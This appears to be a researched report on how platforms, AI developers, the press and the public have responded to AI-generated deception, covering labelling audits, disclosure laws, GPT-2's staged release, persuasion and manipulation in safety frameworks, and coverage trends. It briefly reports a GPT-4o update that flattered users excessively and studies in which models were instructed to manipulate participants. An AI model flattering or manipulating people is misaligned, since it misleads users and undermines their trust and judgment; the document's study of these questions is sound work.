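Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and colleagues tested the labels in 2025. Over three weeks they published 516 posts containing AI-generated images or video on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

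Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Many of the remaining failures had mundane causes. The main standard for recording how a file was made comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Google and OpenAI attach C2PA data to their images, but Meta's generator used a different field in the file, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, the standards body behind that field, Instagram could read it, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently didn't check it.

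These tests were easy, since the tools came from large companies that had mostly agreed to mark their output. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave the marks out. But both audits came before platforms tightened their rules in 2026, so Indicator's figures don't measure how well the current rules work. In May of that year, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that its software would label realistic AI video when the creator had not, and that labels would appear directly below a video or on top of a short one.

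Labelling only some AI-generated images can mislead viewers, who may take an unlabelled image to be real. Suppose that 20 of every 100 realistic images in a feed are AI-generated. If a platform labels 14% of those, as Instagram did, about 17 fakes remain among 97 unlabelled images. An unlabelled image then has an 18% chance of being fake, barely lower than the 20% chance with no labels at all. At LinkedIn's 67%, the chance falls to about 8%, but this could also lead people to trust the remaining fakes more.

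Coverage also affects whether creators disclose their use of AI. YouTube promises that a label alone won't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. That is sensible, because creators would hide their use of AI if disclosing it lost them viewers. Meta now penalizes creators who don't disclose it. But the penalty deters people only if they expect Meta to catch them, and in March it was catching about one image in seven.

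### Small labels are easy to ignore

Even if platforms labeled all AI-generated content, the labels might not achieve much. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, showed people in Canada AI-generated posts with several kinds of label in an imitation of Facebook. Small labels like the ones platforms use had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared a post. Only a full-screen label, which hid the content until the viewer dismissed it, significantly reduced exposure, and no platform used one.

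Altay and Gilardi did find an effect, but only about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Their participants rated headlines one at a time, so they were more likely to notice the label than somebody scrolling through a feed. This may explain the difference between the two studies.

AI labels also weren't designed to show whether content is true, only how it was made. A viewer who sees "AI info" on a war video still has to work out whether the attack happened, a question fact-checkers used to answer for American users of Facebook.

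### Governments have started to require labels

Disclosure was voluntary for the platforms in most countries until recently. Laws now require some of it, though they differ in whom they bind.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, are the most extensive. Companies that offer AI generators must add a visible label to their output and embed hidden data in the file. Platforms must check uploads for that data and warn users when a post is synthetic or appears to be.

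Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake must disclose that, with lighter duties for art and satire. These duties fall mainly on those who make and publish synthetic content, not on the platforms that carry it.

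California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same August day, after legislators postponed it from January. Large AI companies must embed hidden marks in images, video and audio and offer the public a free tool to detect them. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the origin data in a file. This requirement addresses Indicator's repeated finding that platforms don't label marked files they receive. David Evan Harris, who helped write the act, told Indicator that its audit showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

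These laws should make labels common on the output of popular generators, which accounts for a lot of slop and casual fakery but perhaps not the most deliberate deception. Toolmakers who ignore the laws can still leave their output unmarked.

### Did the platforms give up?

Platforms tightened their rules on synthetic content in 2026, as the amount of it grew. If they had simply got used to it, the rules should have kept loosening, so "surrender" doesn't fit the dates. Public annoyance also had some effect. YouTube and Meta both justified their new labels by saying that users had asked for them, and YouTube began testing surveys in which viewers identify slop.

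Google Search's rule is now better targeted, because the company dropped a distinction it couldn't enforce and kept the one that mattered to readers. YouTube's limits on payment take a similar approach, though its limit on music penalises the use of AI itself.

Meta moved from deleting deepfakes to relying on disclosure. It had good reasons for this change and for no longer putting misleading labels on real photographs, but for more than two years its disclosure system missed most of what it was supposed to catch. Its rules on deceptive video loosened in that period. Showing that the harm was accepted without being resolved would also require evidence that it persisted, but nobody has measured what viewers of fake war footage came to believe.

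The December rule fixes the disclosure system but does not bring back prevention. Some members of the Oversight Board had wanted Meta to stop recommending high-risk deceptive content even when it was labelled. Meta instead penalizes leaving the label off. If the rule had existed in June 2025, the page that posted the Haifa video could have labelled it as AI and remained eligible for recommendation, unless a fact-checker intervened first.

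## How have AI companies changed what they forbid and what they test for?

Platforms deal with synthetic content after someone has made it. The companies that build the models can act earlier, by holding a model back or by releasing it with a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with it. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

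### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued any text a person gave it. The company published a much smaller version and a technical paper but withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

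GPT-2 was erratic. OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample, though the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. It sometimes described fires burning under water. It was still a large advance. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching an earlier system's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence.

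OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, so people could study each one before the next came out. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release, 2019 | Parameters, as announced | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | – |
| May | 345 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

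OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full GPT-2 model in November. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no cases of it, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

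The finding was weaker than it sounds because the public had only had the smaller versions until then. OpenAI also argued that the full model was only slightly more credible than the August one. That comparison was sensible because nobody could withdraw the August model, but the gap in credibility between the May and November models was more than four times as large. If a company compares each release only with the one before, it can make a big change in small steps without having to justify the total change.

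### The argument over GPT-2

EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, went further and argued that secrecy was the wrong defence, because a deception, unlike a bomb, loses most of its power once people know about it. In his view, Photoshop had become common without wrecking society because everyone knew that photos could be faked. Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for anyone to misuse directly.

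Eric Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that the model could already write thousands of short, varied comments, which would be enough to fake support without long, coherent essays. The comparison with Photoshop didn't reassure Zelikman either, because people mostly inform each other in words and use pictures to back them up. If nobody could tell software's comments from human ones, websites might have to check that every user was a person. Digg had much the same problem in 2026.

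The two positions were closer than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous model, provided the company named a release date. Zelikman expected someone to copy GPT-2 within months anyway, but valued the delay because it gave lawmakers and researchers time to respond. OpenAI released the model over nine months, which roughly matched what both could have accepted, though the company did not commit to a date at the start.

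Other researchers copied the approach at first. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the large versions of their model Grover, as OpenAI noted that August. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended it as a way to build up examples of handling riskier research later. But a staged release works only if the developer keeps control of the model. When Stability AI tried one in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

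Low observed harm is the best-supported reason for OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2 in full. Its safeguards were limited and it had no product based on the model to sell, so neither explains the decision well. Competition mattered in that others had published larger models by November. The alarm about GPT-2 itself was false. But OpenAI had also said that misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable, and propagandists and spammers have since used better models for most of the misuses it listed.

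### Rules on faces, voices and politics

OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Customers instead sent their text to OpenAI's computers, so the company could see what they were doing and enforce a usage policy by cutting off their access. Since then, OpenAI and other companies have tightened some rules and loosened others.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | OpenAI | Reviews uses of GPT-3 and rules out largely automated social media posting and political campaigning | Strict start |
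| September 2022 | OpenAI | Lets DALL-E 2 users upload and edit pictures of real faces | Looser |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Specifies a ban on mass-produced or targeted campaign material and on campaign chatbots | More specific |
| March 2024 | OpenAI | Announces a voice-cloning tool but withholds it from the public | Cautious |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Allows images of adult public figures unless they opt out | Looser |
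| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion from its safety framework | Looser |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Replaces a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower limits | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation to its safety framework | Tighter |

OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 were broad because it didn't yet know what customers would do. By March 2022 it was reporting misuse that included adverts for dubious medical products and racist role play, which were quite different from the disinformation campaigns it had prepared for.

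OpenAI loosened its rules on faces in two steps and justified each differently. In 2022 it let people edit real faces, and credited better filters. In 2025 it argued from principle. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, wrote that OpenAI did not want to judge who was important enough for special protection, and that it was moving from blanket refusals to preventing specific harms. The old rule had blocked harmless satire, but it had also protected public figures automatically. Now they had to find out about an opt-out and use it.

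Rival products and recent experience both made OpenAI's 2025 change easier. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had been producing images of politicians since August 2024, so OpenAI's refusals no longer kept such images out of circulation. The 2024 elections had also passed without the damage people feared from deepfakes. It is harder to judge whether demand played a part, because people were mostly excited about using OpenAI's new image generator to turn family photos into cartoons.

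Voice cloning followed a similar course. OpenAI's Voice Engine could copy a voice from a 15-second recording, and in March 2024 the company limited it to a few partners, citing that year's elections. The limit did little to keep voice cloning from people who wanted it, because the start-up ElevenLabs had offered it to the public since January 2023. ElevenLabs' tool reportedly produced the voice in the fake Biden robocall.

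By October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy forbade using someone's likeness or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what was authentic. The test had become whether the person agreed and whether anyone was likely to be fooled, much as Google Search and Meta had moved from judging how content was made to judging what it did. The new test fits the harm better, but it is harder to apply than refusing every request that names a politician, because software can't easily tell whether a user has someone's permission.

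OpenAI has kept its written ban on political campaigning. It enforced the ban in January 2024 by suspending the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, and it kept the ban in its October 2025 policy. Anthropic loosened its rule in August 2025 to allow ordinary political writing, but still barred deception and the targeting of voters. Users had complained that the old rule got in the way of policy research and civic education.

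Demand is therefore the one of the four explanations that Anthropic itself gave. The narrower rule also fits the harm better, because a student summarising a tax bill has little in common with the firm that Anthropic had caught running fake political personas that April. However, a campaign can get around the rule by asking for one persuasive speech, then adapting it for different voters without telling Anthropic.

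### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act on its own. The company reasoned that strong persuasion had always been rare because it took so much human effort, while a model could make any content as persuasive as its skill allowed, at almost no cost.

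| Level | What the model's persuasion is comparable to | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | A newspaper opinion piece, or a talk with an ordinary person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their own interest | Stop developing it |

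OpenAI judged a model by the level it reached after safeguards were added. It rated several models as medium, including GPT-4o, and the next level up would have blocked a release. Nobody could say exactly where that level began, and OpenAI had itself called its levels speculative. The AI that later beat elite debaters was clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person, but a lead of a few points in a typed conversation doesn't make it a force in national politics.

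### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It also left persuasion off its new list of "research categories", which included nuclear threats and other risks that needed more study. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set five criteria for a tracked risk and stated that persuasion did not fit them. The company pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not assess persuasion against each criterion, and doing so gives a mixed result.

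| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from AI to severe harm | Arguable, because the path from changed opinions to mass harm is long |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Tests can measure changes of opinion, but not what they do to a country |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Usually falls short, since a stolen election has no death toll or price |
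| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost | Partly met, since propaganda is old but a million cheap private arguments are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Felt at once, or beyond feasible repair | Mostly falls short, though an election is hard to rerun |

Severity alone can't explain the change, because the 2023 framework had a similar threshold, including the same hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI had listed persuasion anyway. The last criterion counts most heavily against persuasion because it leaves out any harm that both builds up slowly and can still be repaired. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this, since a slow harm gives society time to respond that a sudden one doesn't. But people have to notice a slow harm before they can respond to it, and a shifting baseline makes them less likely to notice.

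In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assigned the problem to three existing measures, namely its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI also mentioned its support for standards and state laws on marking AI-generated content, but these deal with deepfakes more than with persuasive chatbots. The change therefore removed a pre-release test without adding an equivalent safeguard.

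Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Etzioni, who had questioned the fanfare over GPT-2, called downgrading the risk of persuasion a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or people under authoritarian governments, even if not catastrophic on average. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies dropped risks just as their systems came closer to posing them.

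A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon. A persuasive model can also talk people out of conspiracy theories. This ambiguity is a problem for a threshold, because a company can refuse to explain how to make nerve gas and lose few customers, but a model that can't explain anything convincingly isn't much use.

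Of the four explanations, better safeguards has the least support, since OpenAI offered no new ones. OpenAI also didn't argue that persuasion had proved weak. The 2024 elections gave it some reason to worry less, though the strongest experiments came later. Competition is plausible, because OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's framework and had been testing for persuasion when Google's framework did not yet cover it. Product demand would also favor the change, because the qualities that make a chatbot useful make it persuasive. But the evidence for both is circumstantial. The documents best support a simpler explanation, that OpenAI narrowed the framework to sudden, physical or very expensive disasters, which excluded persuasion.

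### Manipulation came back through regulation

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI later listed this risk again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet EU and Californian rules. The framework defined the risk to include influence operations and election interference.

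The return was partial, because OpenAI set out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. It described its approach as "exploratory" and argued that monitoring after release would work better than testing before it. This is a fair point about influence operations, where the harm depends on who uses a model and how the message spreads. However, OpenAI had published four levels of persuasion in 2023, and it was now treating the subject as too new to have any.

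Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, attributed the change to the company's own research, though the timing is also consistent with a response to the EU code. The new threshold applies to a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result.

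Google agrees with OpenAI that manipulation is a slower danger but draws a different conclusion. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google gave two reasons to avoid very costly security for a model capable of manipulation: the harm would be slow, and society has its own defences. But it kept manipulation on its list of risks and continued to test for it. OpenAI could have done the same, so the slowness of persuasion did not by itself force its decision.

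*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) described nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a model told to manipulate them, a model without that instruction, or material that involved no AI. They then measured attitudes again and gave participants a choice to make, such as how to invest in a simulation. The models did worst at harmful manipulation on health topics, and success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a good result on investments would reveal little about elections. King also cautioned that behaviour in the laboratory might not match behaviour outside it.

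Google reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people better than non-AI material did, but not significantly better than earlier models, and that it was below the alert threshold. The non-AI baseline is valuable because it stays fixed. If Google compared each model only with the last, it could report "no significant uplift" every time while the total effect grew, which is the weakness in OpenAI's reasoning for GPT-2.

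By October 2026, manipulation had its own section of about 14 pages in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), including testing by outside groups. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse had headings for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation. xAI also tests for manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). But the card came out only months after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, so testing for one risk doesn't show that a company is careful about others.

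OpenAI and Google both take their competitors' releases into account. Google may count the extra risk of a release as low if a similar model is already public with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and remain stricter than the rival. This reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one has a lot of influence over the rest.

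### A written rule is only part of the evidence

OpenAI changed its standard on persuasion openly instead of tolerating breaches of it, so Diane Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance doesn't describe the decision very well. The company also published a reason, so outsiders could object. The kind of drift Vaughan studied would appear in how a company applies its rules, which is much harder to see from outside.

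Policy documents contain little information about how well companies enforce their rules. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described teams that write its usage policies, monitor how people use its products and take action against violators. The description doesn't cover how many violators the teams miss, how quickly they act or how often they punish someone by mistake. A company could loosen a rule and enforce what remains more strictly, or keep a strict rule that its model doesn't follow.

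OpenAI banned targeted campaign material in March 2023, but ChatGPT still wrote messages aimed at particular groups of voters when The Washington Post tested it that August. Someone who read only the policy would have concluded that OpenAI had stopped this use. Days before the 2026 midterms, Ahmed reported that language models were still making election deepfakes.

Definitions can also decide whether a rule applies. In the week that OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not "frontier". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new framework also no longer required tests of models that customers had adapted through further training.

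Outsiders could check enforcement the way Indicator checked platforms' labels. Every few months, they would send each model the same few hundred forbidden and permitted requests through ordinary accounts and publish how many of each it refused. If a model refused fewer forbidden requests while the policy stayed the same, that would suggest that enforcement was drifting. Fewer refusals of permitted requests would only mean that the company was making fewer mistakes.

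## Have the press and the public stopped worrying?

Company rules show only how seriously companies take a harm. To find out whether the press and the public have stopped worrying, we need to measure three things separately: attention (how much people write and talk about a harm), concern (what they tell pollsters) and behaviour (what they do). These can move in different directions. In Moore and colleagues' study of the weather, people stopped tweeting about the heat even though it still made them miserable. Someone can also tell a pollster that AI worries them and still use a chatbot.

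Americans' concern about AI in general has not fallen since 2023, while their use of it has grown quickly. The evidence on press attention is much weaker, because most of it stops in 2024.

### AI news became more alarmed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, 2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, such as the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles date from the end of May 2022 to the end of May 2023, and ChatGPT launched midway through that period. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 afterward.

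Software then labelled the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI. A sentence about artists warning against AI image tools, for example, got the label "Warning", with the artists as the speaker. The team picked out the labels related to danger and found at least one in 37.7% of articles before the launch and 44.8% after it. Later articles mentioned AI more often, which gave each one more chances to receive a danger label. But danger labels also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, so more frequent mentions of AI don't explain the whole increase.

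Two people also read 200 of the danger-related sentences from each half of the year. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuses, such as fraud and exam cheating. Vague warnings about "AI risks" roughly doubled.

The number of articles changed far more than their tone. By these figures, the 18 sites went from publishing about 50 articles a month that mentioned some danger to about 377. If the tone had stayed the same, they would still have published more than 300 such articles a month.

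A smaller study had a similar result. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023, and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards.

Press interest in AI had risen and fallen once before ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI coverage in leading English-language outlets declined after 2018, and Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study in which mentions of AI's risks had dropped by 2020 and 2021. ChatGPT then revived press interest, so a year or two of reduced coverage wouldn't show that it had gone for good.

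### Which risks make the news

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos compared news coverage of AI risks in six countries. They used a language model to sort articles from January 2022 to October 2024 by the risks each described, and an article could count towards several risks.

| Risk | Lowest share of a country's articles | Highest share |
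|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 25.1% (Israel) | 44.6% (South Africa) |
| Malicious use, including disinformation | 31.1% (United States) | 38.6% (Australia) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 15.5% (India) | 25.9% (Israel) |
| Misinformation | 15.4% (Israel) | 21.9% (Australia) |

Outlets also feared different malicious uses of AI depending on their political leaning. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets, some of which worried that governments would use AI to suppress conservative views. Left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

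The least covered risk was overreliance on AI and the loss of human control over decisions, which appeared in about 9% of articles.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries about AI's harms. A quarter discussed economic risks and 18.5% discussed deception and manipulation, often in politics. Only 7.2% discussed threats to human existence.

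Deception was therefore a regular part of AI news but never its main subject. In both studies, the researchers could retrieve only a minority of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls. They also pooled almost three years of news, so we can't tell from their figures whether interest in any one risk rose or fell.

### The coverage data stop too early

Greene, Harper and Nippert-Eng (2026), in *Quantifying the “misinformation beat”*, counted the terms "misinformation", "disinformation", "fake news", "propaganda" and "conspiracy theory" in five large American newspapers from 1987 to 2024. The monthly total peaked at 4,753 in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, and later spikes, including one before the 2024 election, were smaller. The smaller spikes don't necessarily show fatigue, because October 2020 combined a pandemic with a presidential election, and any later month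 would probably look quiet by comparison.

The series also shows that counting a single word can mislead. "Fake news" became less common after 2019, while "misinformation" stayed far more common than it had been before 2016. Someone tracking only "fake news" might have concluded that newspapers were losing interest, when reporters had partly switched to another word. A count of "deepfake" could mislead in the same way now that people also write about "slop".

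The newspaper series isn't specifically about AI, but the Abundance Institute, a think tank, tracked American coverage of AI and elections during the 2024 campaign. For its last report, *Part V*, the institute collected about 46,000 articles that mentioned AI, some form of deception and the election. Half of them appeared in August and September. The institute also picked out 19 incidents from the coverage and found that nearly half had not involved generative AI. The press was partly responding to the expectation of deepfakes.

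The institute's counts for individual incidents are hard to believe. It attributed 17,161 articles, more than a third of the collection, to a single campaign ad by Senator Mike Braun of Indiana. Its filter probably counted articles that matched only a general term such as "AI".

None of these series covers 2025 or 2026, when a loss of interest in AI deception would have had to happen, so the evidence that the press has stopped worrying about deepfakes, bots or AI disinformation is weak. Reporters still wrote about AI ads and deepfakes during the 2026 midterms, but without a comparable count for earlier elections, we can't tell whether coverage rose or fell.

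### Fewer reports can mean less harm or less reporting

One news-based measure that continues past 2024 is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI mishaps. Anyone can contribute, and editors merge all the stories about one event into a single entry. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an analysis for TIME, reports that the number of incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024.

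Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to sort reported AI incidents by type. It showed fewer reports of AI-generated misinformation in 2025, but an eightfold increase since 2022 in reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation. Deliberate disinformation can count as malicious use, so the drop in misinformation reports doesn't show that people used AI less often to deceive the public.

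The drop is also ambiguous because an event has to pass through several hands to reach the database:

entries = harmful events × share that journalists cover × share of those that someone submits

Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen in a year, journalists cover 10% of them, and contributors submit half of those to the database, which gains 50 entries. The next year it gains only 40. The number of events may have fallen to 800 while the coverage and submission rates stayed the same. Or events may have doubled to 2,000 while journalists, who now found them ordinary, covered only 4%. The number of entries alone can't show whether harmful events became more or less common.

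To tell these apart, we would need a count that doesn't depend on the news, such as fraud complaints to banks or the police. If complaints about AI impersonation rose while news reports of it fell, journalists would probably have lost interest. The database is also a limited measure of attention because it merges stories about the same event, so an event with 500 stories gets one entry, the same as an event with one story.

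Counts can also rise because the press is paying closer attention to AI. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that this explains part of the growth. It probably doesn't explain all of the increase in malicious use, which grew much faster than incidents overall, though reporters may have become especially interested in scams. The sorting tool also hasn't been fully validated.

Atherton warned against letting present harms become "part of the background noise". An incident database is poorly suited to detecting this when harms are gradual. Mylius pointed out that disinformation and the loss of privacy are less obvious in any single incident, but they add up.

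### What ChatGPT users post about

Online posts show what users choose to discuss rather than what journalists consider newsworthy. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Software grouped the posts into topics, and a language model then checked each post against each topic.

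| Topic | Share of posts, January 2023 | Share of posts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Ethical, legal or copyright concerns | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Societal impacts, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% |
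| Attachment to AI or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025 peak) |

Dai and colleagues call the overall trend normalization. They assume that people post about whatever seems new or stirs strong feelings, so a topic can fade from the forum while the activity becomes more common. The drop in posts about studying with ChatGPT, for example, doesn't mean students stopped using it. The weather tweets faded in much the same way.

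Worry persisted as the novelty faded. Posts about societal risks and controversies held almost steady, and posts about privacy roughly tripled as people told ChatGPT more about themselves. But when the software drew up a new list of topics in April 2024, it no longer included one covering controversy, danger and bans, and it added one about low-quality AI-generated content. At least on this forum, some of the conversation seems to have shifted from danger to annoyance.

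The forum doesn't represent the public, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people who avoid chatbots have little reason to post on a forum about one. But about half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before, so the trends don't just reflect a few regulars changing their interests.

The most striking change was a rise in posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it. Both began to increase in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. OpenAI had made other changes around then, such as giving ChatGPT a memory, so GPT-4o may not be the only cause. The number of posts also doesn't measure harm, since one in five of those about therapy said ChatGPT had helped.

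These posts suggest that emotional use mattered more than its frequency would indicate. OpenAI's researchers found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional attachment or support. This kind of reliance also belongs to the category that Allaham and colleagues found the news covered least.

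### How an automatic alert would work

Dai and colleagues asked whether someone could have spotted the change as it happened. Their monitoring method is like starting with $1 and betting every day that a topic has become more common.

1. Software learns a list of 64 topics from past posts, and a person chooses which ones to watch.
2. For each chosen topic, the program records its past share of posts and sets a bar 5% higher. A topic that used to make up 2% of posts has a bar of 2.1%.
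3. Each day the gambler's money grows if the topic's share is above the bar and shrinks if it is below. The program multiplies the money by 1 + λ(today's share − the bar), where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the size of the bet, based on how earlier days went.
4. When the money passes $10, the program raises an alert.

If the topic has not really risen above the bar, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most one in ten, however often anyone checks. With an ordinary statistical test, checking every day would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Watching several topics at once requires a limit higher than $10 for each.

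This caution makes the method slow. Suppose the topic with a bar of 2.1% jumps to 4% of posts and stays there. Even with the largest bet allowed, the money grows by only 1.9% a day and takes about four months to pass $10.

A separate test checks whether the list of topics still describes new posts well. When the fit becomes too poor, the software learns a new list from all the posts so far. In a rerun of the three years of data, this happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.

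In that rerun, the earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024. The wider public argument began about six months later, after OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. But the October alert depended on the list from April 2024. With the original list from March 2023, the program never raised an alert, because that list's therapy topic matched later posts poorly. The researchers also knew when they did the rerun that therapy was worth watching, whereas someone in 2024 would have had to choose it from 64 topics.

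OpenAI had already discussed the risk of emotional reliance in a safety document in August 2024, but an alert would have given outsiders evidence that this kind of use was growing. The method also compares the present with a recorded baseline, which, unlike human memory, doesn't drift as people get used to things.

### Concern rose in 2023 and stayed high

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in everyday life mainly concerns them, mainly excites them, or does both equally. The wording was slightly different in 2021, when the question used the term "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included an explanation of what they were. The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

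| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came in the first months after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues found that news coverage also surged in those months and became more alarmed in tone. The coverage may have worried people, or ChatGPT may have caused both changes. In the three years since, the share who are more concerned has neither fallen nor risen much, even though the amount of AI in people's lives has grown a great deal.

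A survey can find concern that wouldn't show up in ordinary conversation, because the pollster raises the subject, while people posting online have to think it worth mentioning. Answers to Pew's surveys could therefore hold steady even as people bring up AI less often.

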